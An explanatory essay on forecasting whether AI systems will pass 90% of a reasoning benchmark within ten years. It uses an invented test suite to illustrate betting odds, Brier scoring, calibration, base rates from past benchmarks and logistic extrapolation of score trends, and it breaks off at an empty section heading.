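# Forecasting and betting on whether AI systems will pass most of a reasoning test suite within ten years

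## What exactly is being predicted, and how is such a prediction scored?

Researchers compare AI systems with tests called benchmarks. Scores tend to rise over time, so people forecast when a score will reach some level, and a few of them bet money on it. In one common kind of forecast, the forecaster assigns a probability to the claim that some AI system will get most of a named reasoning test right within about ten years. When the date comes, somebody checks the best score to see whether the claim was true.

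The bigger question behind such forecasts is often whether machines will come to reason as well as people do, which many writers put in terms of artificial general intelligence (AGI). But nobody could settle whether a forecast of AGI itself had come true. *A Definition of AGI* opens by objecting that the term has no concrete definition. Arseny Moskvichev, a machine learning engineer quoted in Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, thinks there is no reliable way to identify so vague a goal. The definition also changes as the systems improve, which is the theme of Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. Two people can disagree for decades about whether a machine is intelligent, but they can soon settle whether it got 360 out of 400 questions right if they agreed beforehand on the questions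 and the marking.

Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from its users, asks *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). The question's resolution criteria (the written rules for deciding how it came out) define "weakly general AI" as a single system that can do four things. It must pass a Turing test by holding a typed conversation that judges take for a human's. It must score at least 90% on a set of pronoun puzzles and reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics part of the SAT, an American college entrance exam. It must also learn to explore the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than a hundred hours of play. Forecasters are therefore predicting when one system will meet all four requirements, even if they define general intelligence differently.

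### What a reasoning benchmark is

In AI, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* has much the same definition. Each item typically pairs an input with the output that the test's makers count as correct. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) traces the word to land surveying, where a "bench mark" was a groove that held a levelling rod and served as the reference point for other heights.

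*FSLI* (2025), a paper on ordering puzzles, gives an example from BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks for language models (the programs behind chatbots). An antique car show has a sedan, a convertible and a truck. The truck is the newest, and the sedan is older than the convertible. The system has to judge whether statements about the order are true. "The convertible is the oldest" is false, because the sedan is. Harder versions have five or seven objects, so there are more relations to track.

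Other reasoning tests look quite different, because "reasoning" is a label for whatever mixture of skills a test's makers include. In ARC-AGI, which François Chollet released in 2019, the system has to work out a rule from a few examples of coloured squares on a grid, as Science News describes. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) lists eleven broad skills behind the 23 tasks of an older suite, BIG-Bench Hard, ranging from deductive logic and arithmetic to understanding humour.

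The pass rate is the share of items that a system gets right under stated conditions, so 300 right out of 400 is 75%. Most tests mark an item right or wrong and, as *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out, give no credit for "I don't know". A system that doesn't know the answer therefore does best to guess, and on true-or-false items like the car puzzle, random guessing would get about half right.

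A pass rate depends on which items the test's makers chose, so equal gains in score may not reflect equal gains in ability. In *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, Lizka (2026) argues that a system that solves half of FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematics problems, is not halfway to automating mathematics. For *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tried every candidate question on the leading models and rejected those the models could answer, which more or less guarantees low scores at the start. Lizka still thinks such tests are fine for checking milestones, meaning whether a model can do some particular thing yet, and this kind of forecast needs only that.

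The milestone is a threshold, the pass rate at which the prediction counts as true. Whoever asks the question has to set it, because benchmarks rarely define an adequate score, as *Reality Check* (2025) points out. Ninety per cent is a natural choice, since it is roughly where some well-known tests reached what the field calls saturation, when top scores are so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates one system from another. According to *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, BIG-Bench Hard disappeared from reports on new models once the latest models scored above 90% on it. Phan and colleagues built their exam because scores on MMLU, an older test of academic knowledge, had also passed 90%.

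### What the loose version leaves open

Two people could both accept the prediction "AI will pass most of this test in ten years" while having different events in mind.

In such a prediction, "AI" could mean a model alone or a model inside a harness, the software that controls its prompts, tools, memory and number of attempts during the test. The cost of running the system also matters. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on ARC-AGI. Someone who pictured an ordinary chatbot answering each question once was not forecasting a score achieved with that much computing.

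A test may also exist in several versions. *Humanity's Last Exam* has 2,500 public questions and a separate private set, and other researchers have since checked and revised the public ones. *HLE-Verified* (2026) reports each model's accuracy on both the raw and the revised questions. A forecast that names only the exam doesn't specify which of these scores it predicts.

"Most" could mean 51% or 95%, and whether a system reaches that threshold also depends on how its runs are counted. *HLE-Verified* ran every model five times on each item and averaged the results. Another evaluation might report a single run or the best of several.

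Finally, someone has to test the model and decide whether it passed, which may be its developer or the test's maintainers. *Reality Check* notes that evaluators often let one language model mark the answers of another. Eriksson and colleagues mention earlier work that lists small differences in how people run the same benchmark among common benchmarking failures. If the question leaves any of these points open, it can lead to a dispute once money depends on the answer.

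### An invented example: suite S

The running example is a made-up test called Suite S, which has 400 private items, a 90% threshold and a deadline of 31 December 2036. The prediction is that by then some AI system will have answered at least 360 items correctly. A score of 359 would fall short, even though a newspaper would round 89.75% up to 90%.

"Private" means that the suite's keepers have not published its items. This is meant to prevent contamination, which occurs when test items or their answers end up in a system's training data and inflate its scores. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (2025) names the open sharing of benchmarks as one cause.

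Even on a clean test, a score depends partly on luck. A system with an 89% chance of getting each item of S right, independently of the others, will reach 360 in about 29% of single runs, although its long-run average is below the threshold. If the rule uses the average of five runs, the chance drops to about 8%. The assumption of equal, independent chances is crude. Real items vary in difficulty, which makes repeated runs of one system agree more closely. Since the prediction is about *some* AI system, only the best result matters, and every developer who tries adds another chance of reaching the threshold.

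A score of 360 would not by itself show that the system can reason. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats a benchmark score as a proxy that is evidence of wider ability only if the model did not train on the test data and did learn the concepts being tested. A system can fail the second condition by learning a shortcut. In one BIG-Bench Hard task, the system must name a shape from its drawing commands, and *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* reports that the answer was "triangle" whenever there were three line commands. A system could learn that pattern without knowing any geometry. If it reached 360 through such shortcuts, the prediction about suite S would still come true, because the prediction concerns only the score.

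### Probability, odds and the break-even point

A forecaster who gives the prediction about S a probability of 0.9 regards it as about as likely as drawing a white ball from an urn with nine white balls and one black. Some sites ask for a whole spread of dates instead, from which one can read off a probability for any deadline. In August 2025 the combined forecast on Metaculus for "weakly general AI" had its midpoint in April 2027, with a quarter of the probability before 9 January 2026 and a quarter after 5 June 2030. The users as a group were thus giving the event a 75% chance of happening by June 2030. (By July 2026 the midpoint on the site's list of AGI questions had slipped to August 2028.)

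A bet expresses the same kind of judgement in money. Suppose that Anna risks $300 to win $100 that a system will reach the threshold on suite S in time. If *p* is her probability, her expected gain in dollars is

100 × *p* − 300 × (1 − *p*).

This is zero when *p* = 300 / (300 + 100) = 0.75. In general, the break-even probability is the amount risked, divided by the amount risked plus the amount to be won. Anna expects to gain $20 if her probability is 80% and to lose $20 if it is 70%. Her opponent risks $100 to win $300, so he breaks even at a 25% chance that every system falls short, which is the same as a 75% chance that at least one succeeds. The bet therefore looks good to both of them only if her probability is above 75% and his is below it.

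Odds of 3 to 1 on correspond to a probability of 75%, even money to 50%, and risking $900 to win $100 to 90%. *Betting*, a page on LessWrong, a forum devoted to clear reasoning, gives the usual argument for taking bets seriously, which is that people offered a bet that looks profitable on their stated beliefs should generally accept it or change those beliefs. The page allows for exceptions, including doubt about whether the other side will pay. That doubt is significant for a bet lasting ten years.

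### Scoring a forecast

Forecasts without money need some other way of keeping score. The most common one goes back to Glenn Brier, a statistician at the US Weather Bureau, who proposed it in 1950. Write 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, subtract this from the stated probability, and square the difference. Lower is better. A forecast of 0.9 for suite S scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if a system reaches the threshold by the deadline, and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if none does. (Some versions add up the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every number, so it is worth checking which version a table uses.)

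The penalty for confident error gives forecasters a reason to state the probability they actually believe, though it looks harsh. The last column shows the average score that someone who believes the probability is 90% should expect from stating various numbers.

| Stated probability | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't | Expected score for someone who believes 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
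| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.0625 | 0.5625 | 0.1125 |
| 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 0.0981 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |

Whatever a person believes, stating that belief truthfully gives the best expected score. If they believe *p* and state *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². Only the last term depends on what they state, and it is smallest, at zero, when *q* = *p*. A scoring rule that favors truthful answers in this way is called proper. Many reasonable-looking rules are not proper. If the score were the absolute difference instead of its square, someone who believed 90% would expect a score of 0.18 from stating 90% and 0.10 from stating 100%, so they would do better to exaggerate.

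A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time, so calibration can only be judged over many forecasts. The term is also used in AI testing, which can cause confusion. *HLE-Verified*, for example, reports a "calibration error" that compares a model's stated confidence in its answers with how often they are right. That error describes the model taking the test, not whoever is making a forecast about suite S.

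A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing much. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes a model that gets everything wrong, states 0% confidence each time, and so has a calibration error of zero. Similarly, a forecaster who knows that half of all such questions come out "yes" can answer 50% to every one and be perfectly calibrated, but those answers don't show which outcomes are more likely. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, answering 50% always scores 0.25, while someone who can tell the likely cases from the unlikely ones will average less.

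### Why one ten-year question can't show calibration

Suppose that Anna gives a 0.9 probability of success on suite S, Ben gives 0.6, and a system reaches 360 in 2033. Anna scores 0.01 and Ben 0.16. This doesn't show that 0.9 was the better judgement in 2026, because events with a 60% chance also happen more often than not. The success is only one and a half times as likely under Anna's forecast as under Ben's (0.9 / 0.6), which is weak evidence for hers. If the deadline passes without a success, that outcome is four times as likely under Ben's forecast (0.4 / 0.1). This is stronger evidence, but Anna's forecast could still have been right, since it allowed a one in ten chance of failure. If a system does succeed, a third person who had claimed certainty of success would beat both of them with a perfect score of zero.

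Checking a forecaster's calibration requires many resolved questions. Suppose a forecaster's 90% predictions come true only 80% of the time. If the forecaster were well calibrated, the observed share over *n* independent questions would scatter around 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.3 / √*n*, so *n* has to be 36 for the gap of 0.1 to equal two standard deviations. Thirty-six ten-year questions asked one after another would take 360 years. Forecasters can build a record faster on questions that close within months, but applying that record to ten-year questions assumes that skill over months carries over to a decade. Asking 36 benchmark questions at once, all with the same deadline in 2036, would help less than asking 36 independent questions, since an unusually fast or slow decade for AI would push most of the answers in the same direction.

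## How long have earlier reasoning tests lasted before AI systems passed most of them?

Anna and Ben may have to wait until 2036 to see how their forecasts for the invented suite S turn out. In the meantime, they can work out what share of older tests AI systems passed within ten years. Forecasters call that share a base rate and the set of cases behind it a reference class. The method requires judgment, mainly in choosing the cases and deciding what to do with tests that are only a year or two old.

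The table below uses a threshold of 90% to match suite S. The oldest test, the Winograd Schema Challenge, consists of pronoun puzzles like those in the Metaculus question, such as working out what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big". GLUE and SuperGLUE each average the scores from several language tasks, so a 90 on them isn't strictly a pass rate. MATH contains problems from school mathematics competitions, GPQA Diamond contains 198 graduate-level science questions, and FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath.

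| Test | Launch | Best score around launch | When a system first reached 90% | Years unpassed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd Schema Challenge | 2011 | 58% (first contest, 2016; guessing gives about 50%) | 2019 | 8 |
| GLUE | April 2018 | about 70 | December 2019 | 1.7 |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | about 71 | January 2021 | 1.7 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | 21% (first contest, 2020) | December 2025 | 6.1 |
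| MMLU | September 2020 | 44% | December 2023 | 3.3 |
| MATH | March 2021 | 7% | September 2024 | 3.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | November 2023 | 39% | November 2025 | 2.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | under 10% | **Not yet** (55.5% in summer 2026) | 1.6 so far |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | under 5% | **Not by the end of 2025** (54%) | 0.7 by then |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | about 5% | September 2026 | 1.2 |
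| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | under 1% | September 2026, on one of two harnesses | 0.4 |

Several of these dates would change under a slightly different rule. Google's Gemini Ultra scored 90.0% on MMLU by sampling 32 answers to each question. It scored about 84% with the ordinary procedure, so the date would be 2024 under a stricter rule. The MATH result comes from a subset of 500 problems. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) notes that developers had switched to this subset. On ARC-AGI-1, an unreleased OpenAI model reached 88% a year before any system reached 90%.

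The recent rows need more careful reading. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports that OpenAI's newest flagship model scored 62.7% on a standard harness and 99.9% on one that uses OpenAI's own memory features. The FrontierMath date relies on OpenAI's claim, in *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model scored 98% on a corrected set of problems. For Humanity's Last Exam, the highest score in *All evaluations*, from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests other companies' models, is 55.5%. For ARC-AGI-2, *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 54%, which the foundation verified in the last quarter of 2025, for a harness built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

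Still, systems passed all seven of the tests launched before 2024, and none of those tests took ten years. The median was 3.3 years.

### From the table to a base rate

The strictest count includes only tests that are at least ten years old, since newer ones haven't had the full ten years. That leaves one test, the Winograd Schema Challenge, which AI systems passed. The resulting pass rate is 100%, but a single case is too little evidence to justify a forecast of 100%.

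Laplace's rule, named after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, is the usual remedy for small samples. After *s* successes in *n* cases, it puts the probability of success in the next case at

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

The rule follows from assuming, before seeing any cases, that every long-run success rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely. It gives 1/2 with no cases and 2/3 with one success in one case.

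Ignoring every test since 2016 wastes a lot of information, though. If systems passed a test after three years, they passed it within ten, however recent the test is. The difficulty is with the unpassed ones. Humanity's Last Exam has more than eight years left before anyone can call it a failure, so it seems natural to leave it out. But leaving it out while keeping FrontierMath Tier 4, which is younger, would mean that recent tests enter the count only if systems have passed them, and the result would come out too high. A fairer rule selects tests by launch date alone. For the seven tests from before 2024, all passed, Laplace's rule gives 8/9, or about 89%. (Even this cut-off is a little convenient, since it falls just before the first test without an answer.)

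A longer list gives a similar figure if we treat the young tests in the same way. Deveci and Ataman collected 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used to evaluate their models, and found that at least one model from the three companies had scored 80% or more on 27 of them. Applying Laplace's rule directly to those numbers gives 28/54, or 52%, which looks much worse for Anna.

But 15 of the 25 unpassed tests dated from 2025 and another eight from 2024. Without those 23, AI systems had passed 27 of the remaining 29 tests, and the rule gives 90%. That estimate is too high, because some of the 27 passed tests must also date from 2024 or 2025 and should be excluded. Excluding ten of them lowers the estimate to 86%, and excluding fifteen lowers it to 81%. These estimates all use a passing threshold of 80%, which is easier to reach than the 90% for suite S.

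Deveci and Ataman's data support the view that few tests stayed unpassed for more than two years. Their claim that models had already passed nearly all the benchmarks released before 2025 overstates their own results. Ten of those benchmarks were still unpassed, so models had passed at most 27 out of 37.

Laplace's rule also assumes that the cases are independent, but tests from the same few years are not. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) compared 19 language models' scores on the same five tests, including MMLU, MATH and GPQA Diamond, and found that a single common factor accounted for 90% of the variation. Some of that is because later models tend to be better at everything, but this is also why the passes on MMLU, MATH and GPQA Diamond, which all came within two years of each other, are not independent. If the seven passes carry only as much information as three independent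 ones would, Laplace's rule gives 4/5 instead of 8/9.

### Using the time each test took

The calculations so far ask only whether systems passed a test. The time they took is also informative, and the simplest way to use it is to assume a constant hazard, meaning that an unpassed test has the same probability *h* of falling to some system in every year. The chance that it remains unpassed after one year is 1 − *h*, after two years (1 − *h*)², and after ten years (1 − *h*)¹⁰. So the probability that some system passes it within ten years is

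1 − (1 − *h*)¹⁰.

A 5% chance each year that AI systems pass most of the suite gives a 40% chance over the decade. A yearly chance of 10% gives 65%, 20% gives 89% and 30% gives 97%. Modest disagreements about the yearly chance therefore lead to large disagreements about the decade when the yearly chance is low, but they make little difference once it is above about 20%.

We can estimate *h* by adding up the last column of the table, which shows that the eleven tests spent a total of about 30 years unpassed. Systems passed nine of them, counting the better ARC-AGI-3 result, for a rate of 0.3 passes per test-year. Since a test stops contributing time as soon as a system passes it, often partway through a year, this rate corresponds to a yearly probability of 1 − e^(−0.3), or 26%, and to a ten-year probability of 95%. If ARC-AGI-3 counts as unpassed, the ten-year probability falls only to 93%.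 An advantage of this method is that it can include young tests without treating them as failures. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, adds 1.6 years without a pass.

The figure is still too high, because it assumes that all tests are equally hard to pass. Suppose half of all tests are easy, with a 40% chance of being passed each year, and half are hard, with a 3% chance. Putting the average, 21.5%, into the formula gives 91%. But over ten years systems would pass more than 99% of the easy tests and only 26% of the hard ones, or 63% overall. Whenever tests differ in difficulty, putting their average yearly chance into the formula overstates the result. The table can't show how large the error is, because it includes only two unpassed tests, both recent, and so gives little evidence of how many hard tests exist.

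### Are these the right tests to count?

All eleven tests are famous, which attracts effort. Chollet and colleagues counted 1,455 teams and 15,154 entries in one year's competition on ARC-AGI-2. An obscure test attracts far fewer entries, and its best score may stay low only because nobody runs new systems on it.

Larger samples are also skewed toward widely used tests. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports from model developers but kept only those that appeared in at least five reports and had a reasonably current leaderboard, later adding some others to fill gaps. Deveci and Ataman observed that companies also stop reporting a test once their models do well on it. This mostly hides tests that systems have already passed, so it distorts a base rate less than the disappearance of tests that drew little interest.

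There is a real risk that official scoring of suite S will end early, and it is greater than for a public test because outsiders can't run S. If the maintainers run out of money in 2029, no system will get an official score of 360 after that, even if systems in 2036 are capable of it.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* measures whether the top models on a test can be told apart, rather than whether they pass most of it, so its results are not direct evidence against an estimate near 89%. Akhtar and colleagues took the gap between the best and fifth-best models on each test and divided it by an estimate of the noise in that gap to get a number *R*. They then computed a saturation index, exp(−*R*²), which is close to 1 when the gap is small relative to the noise. Saturation was high for 29 of the 60 benchmarks. The share was 42.9% for tests under two years old and 54.5% for those more than five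 years old, but the trend with age is weak enough that it could be due to chance.

Akhtar and colleagues' 54.5% can't be read as the share of old tests that systems have passed. If the top five systems all scored between 36% and 40% on the invented suite S, the index would be about 0.93, in the highest of its five bands, although no system would be near 90%. Akhtar and colleagues call this case stagnation. On a test with 10,000 items, a best score of 99% and a fifth-best of 90% would produce an index close to zero.

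Private tests in the study were no less saturated than public ones, which suggests that keeping the items of suite S secret won't by itself hold scores down for long. The evidence is thin, since only four of the 60 tests were private.

Test-makers have also become much better at making tests hard. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that the best models score between 0.1% and 10% when a test launches. It also passes on advice from Ofir Press, who created the programming test SWE-bench, to write questions so difficult that models three times as good would still score zero. In the table, launch scores were around 70 for GLUE and SuperGLUE but have been below 10% for every test since 2025.

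There is little sign that tests with lower starting scores last longer. MATH started at 7% and lasted about as long as MMLU, which started at 44%. FrontierMath Tier 4 lasted fourteen months, and ARC-AGI-3 lasted less than six months if one accepts the result from the better harness. This is partly a selection effect, because a test from 2025 can appear in the table as passed only if AI systems passed it quickly. Humanity's Last Exam is from the same period and hasn't been passed quickly. Still, a forecaster who cuts the base rate sharply because new tests are harder has to explain why AI systems have so quickly passed tests on which they started near zero.

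### The tests that lasted longest

The Winograd Schema Challenge and ARC-AGI-1 lasted longest and have similar histories. The best system in the 2016 Winograd contest did only a little better than guessing on its pronoun puzzles. Three years later, after researchers had begun training large language models on large amounts of text and then adapting them to particular tasks, one model reached 90%.

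ARC-AGI-1 was easy for people. François Chollet and colleagues report that two testers scored 97% and 98% on its private tasks. According to ARC Prize, Chollet hypothesized in 2019 that existing approaches could not easily beat it, and he was right for about five years, until OpenAI introduced its o3 models, which work through a problem at length before answering. ARC Prize argued in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* that no amount of extra computing would have got the same results from the older GPT-4.

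In both cases the yearly chance of a pass was low for years and then suddenly high, so a constant hazard rate does not fit. A forecaster in 2023 who extrapolated from the slow progress on ARC-AGI-1 would have been badly wrong. When progress on a test has been slow, whether AI systems pass it within ten years depends mostly on whether somebody finds a new method in that time.

ActivityNet, a 2015 test of recognising human activities in video, is the clearest case of a test that outlasted ten years, but it is missing from the table. Deveci and Ataman found no score of 80% on only two tests from before 2024, ActivityNet and EgoSchema, and both use video. Adding ActivityNet to the strict count of ten-year-old tests makes it one pass out of two, for which Laplace's rule gives 50%. It isn't clear how much the lack of an 80% score is due to the difficulty of video and how much to companies not reporting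 results on an old test.

Errors in a test can also keep AI systems from passing it. When Krakauer fitted growth curves to the best scores over time, the curves levelled off at 94% for MMLU and 92% for GPQA Diamond, only slightly above a threshold of 90%. These fits are rough (the same method put the ceiling of HumanEval, a programming test, at 104%), but faulty items are one reason scores might stop short of 100%. If more than 40 of suite S's 400 official answers are wrong, a system that answers every question correctly will still fall short of 360.

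Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), from the research group behind FrontierMath, argues that the traditional design for reasoning tests is finished. Those tests use text-only questions that are easy to grade and that human experts can answer within several hours, and better than AI systems can. Epoch AI expects tests to last longer if they drop at least one of these features. When its staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models at which step of the manual each part first appeared, the best models scored about 40%.

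Long, messy professional work looks harder still. On *DAYJOB*, a test of tax work from Surge AI, which sells data and evaluations to AI developers, the strongest model passes 10.8% of attempts. But a low score today is weak evidence that a test will last. In May 2026, Epoch AI's article tentatively listed ARC-AGI among the visual tests with room for improvement, and four months later a system had scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI's newest version. The article also mentions a test of handling very long inputs on which the best score was under 40% until one new model scored 80%.

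Which of these histories applies to suite S depends on what its 400 items are like. If they are text puzzles with short answers that an expert could work out in an afternoon, S belongs with the tests in the table, and 80% to 90% is a reasonable starting figure for a pass by the end of 2036. The 95% from the hazard calculation is too high, because the passes overlap so much and so little is known about tests that AI systems are slow to pass. If the items involve video or days of open-ended work, there is hardly any ten-year record, and history supports little more than the 50% to 67% from the strict count.

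## How can a trend in scores be turned into a probability for a date?

A base rate ignores how well systems are doing on the test in question. Once a few of them have taken it, a forecaster can also extend their scores into the future. Take the invented suite S, and suppose that the best score was 10% at the end of 2025 and is 30% at the end of 2026. (These scores are as made up as the suite.)

A straight line fits the trend poorly because scores rise fastest in the middle of the range. At 20 points a year, the best score would reach 50% at the end of 2027, 90% at the end of 2029 and 110% a year later. Extending the line backwards gives minus 10% for 2024. The line assumes that a year of progress always adds the same number of correct answers, but a better system gains only a few when nearly every item is far too hard, and there are few left to gain once a system gets nearly everything right.

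A logistic curve has this S shape. To draw one, the forecaster converts each score *p* into its log-odds,

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)),

and assumes that the log-odds rise by the same amount every year. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, a score of 10% has −2.197 and a score of 90% has +2.197. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so extending them never produces an impossible score. The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)) turns log-odds of *x* back into a score.

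### How much of a slowdown can suite S take?

On suite S, the log-odds rose by 1.350 during 2026, from −2.197 to −0.847. They must rise another 3.044 for the score to reach 90%. At the same rate, that would take 3.044 / 1.350, or about 2.3 years, so a system would reach 360 items in spring 2029. The next table shows what happens if progress is slower from 2027 on.

| Speed compared with 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2029 | End of 2031 | End of 2036 | Years until 90% |
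|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 62% | 96% | over 99% | over 99% | 2.3 |
| Half | 46% | 76% | 93% | over 99% | 4.5 |
| A quarter | 38% | 54% | 70% | 93% | 9.0 |
| An eighth | 34% | 42% | 50% | 70% | 18.0 |

To meet the deadline at the end of 2036, the log-odds have to rise by an average of 0.304 a year, which is 23% of the 2026 rate. Someone who doubts the prediction therefore has to expect progress to slow by more than three-quarters on average. If the deadline were the end of 2029, the same forecast would fail if progress slowed by slightly more than a quarter.

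### One scale for systems and tests

Two scores on one test are weak evidence of a trend, but results from other tests can help if there is a way to compare them. Item response theory, which educational testers use to compare students who sat different exams, provides one. Its two-parameter version subtracts an item's difficulty from a person's ability, multiplies the difference by a number for how sharply the item separates strong from weak candidates, and uses a logistic function to convert the result into the chance that the person gets the item right.

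Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied the same idea to whole tests. Their formula is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the system's capability, *D* is the test's difficulty and α is the test's slope. A system whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. They fitted the formula to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 tests by looking for the values of *C*, *D* and α that made the squared errors smallest. The tests don't all need to have the same models on them. If enough models have taken both an easy test and a harder one, their scores link the two.

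The fit uses no dates, yet the capability of the best models rose in roughly a straight line over time, by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). A year's progress is about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

Epoch AI, where Ho and Denain work, publishes an updated version called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI chose its arbitrary units so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models. Models without extended reasoning gained only 6 points a year.

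The formula also explains why a straight line in log-odds is a reasonable assumption for suite S. The log-odds of a score are α(*C* − *D*), so if capability rises by 14 points a year, the log-odds rise by 14 × α each year. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a slope, α, of 0.21 for ARC-AGI and 0.08 for WeirdML, a coding test. At 14 points a year, the best score would go from 10% to 90% in a year and a half on ARC-AGI and in almost four years on WeirdML. A test with a shallow slope has items of widely varying difficulty, so scores on it rise more slowly.

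The made-up rise of 1.35 on suite S corresponds to a slope of about 0.096, not far from WeirdML's. If the whole field slowed from 14 points a year to 6, the pace of the non-reasoning models, scores on suite S would take 5.3 years instead of 2.3 to reach the threshold, but they would still reach it in early 2032.

Measurement error in the index hardly matters over a decade. The 90% interval for GPT-5.5 Pro, one of the highest-scoring models of spring 2026, runs from 159 to 165, a range equal to about five months of progress. The choice of which years to include matters more. When Ho and colleagues added the sparse data from before 2023, the estimated pace fell from 0.55 to 0.42 units a year, with an interval of 0.37 to 0.46 that barely touches the interval for the first estimate. Such intervals cover the scatter around a chosen trend but not the uncertainty about which trend to choose.

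A single number for capability is also a simplification. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that people and AI models can't share one scale of difficulty, because some tests are trivial for people and hard for models. It tries measuring four separate abilities instead. If suite S were trivial for people and hard for models, its own scores would be a better guide than the pace of the index.

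### How well have such methods predicted scores?

Before 2025, much of this work tried to predict scores from training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. David Owen found in 2024 that compute predicted overall scores on BIG-bench moderately well but scores on its individual tasks poorly. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, noted that researchers often fit such curves to only three to five models from one family, and that the results hold only for that family. They proposed extracting a common measure of capability from the scores themselves. For a question about the best system from any developer, a more basic problem is that developers of leading models mostly no longer publish their training compute.

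Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six methods by backtesting, which means fitting a method to older data and checking it against newer data. They sorted 38 models by release date into four groups, fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. Each method used either a model's release date or its compute as input. Some predicted the score directly, and others first predicted an intermediate measure, such as the main common factor in the models' scores on other tests or the Elo rating, which comes from people choosing the better of two models' answers. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) for the best models, averaged over six tests.

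| Starting point | Straight to the score | Through the common factor | Through the Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | 12.5 points | 8.2 points | 9.5 points |
| Training compute | 11.9 points | 10.5 points | 19.7 points |

Release date predicted scores about as well as compute did, or better, and anyone can look up a release date. But some of the periods that Pimpale and colleagues predicted were only two months long, so these errors are no guide to the errors over ten years. The effect of an error on the predicted date also depends on the score at the time. On suite S at full speed, an error of 10 points shifts the date by about four months in 2027, when the score climbs from 30% to 62%, and by a year in 2029, when it climbs from 86% to 96%.

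The logistic curve is used partly for convenience. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and it fitted their scores equally well. Both were off by about 10 percentage points on average.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight shapes of trend in a similar way, mainly by how well they predicted the next six months. It used four measures: the ECI, an index of mathematics tests, an index of WeirdML results, and the length of tasks that models can complete. On all but WeirdML, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and a shallower one for the rest. Several accelerating curves fit nearly as well, though, so Epoch AI couldn't determine the growth rate. A straight line and a gently accelerating curve are hard to tell apart over six months but give very different predictions over ten years. The difference matters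 little for a forecast for suite S, because every one of those curves takes S past 90% well before 2036.

WeirdML showed no speed-up, which Epoch AI suggests may be because models get only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI also warns that the other measures are weighted toward programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers, so developers can train models by trial and error. Whether scores on suite S will speed up in the same way depends on how similar its items are to those in the other tests.

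### Two points always fit

Some logistic curve fits any two scores exactly, so a two-point fit can't show whether a logistic curve is the wrong model. That uncertainty matters more than chance variation in the test items. If each of the 400 items were an independent draw, a 95% interval for the time until scores reach 90% would run from about 1.7 to 3.3 years, well before the deadline.

Differences in how people ran the test can cause much larger errors. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* notes that OpenAI reported a FrontierMath score of 32% for its model o3-mini with a programming tool, while Epoch AI got 11% with its own harness. The gap is 1.34 in log-odds, almost exactly the rise on suite S in 2026. If the 10% score on suite S came from a plain harness and the 30% score from an elaborate one, there may have been no underlying progress.

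A forecaster who has only two scores should check that both were obtained under the same conditions, then move the estimated rate of improvement part of the way towards the rate seen on similar tests. There is usually reason to lower the estimate, because people tend to start forecasting a test after a large jump in scores, and the next year's gain is smaller on average.

### Sudden jumps

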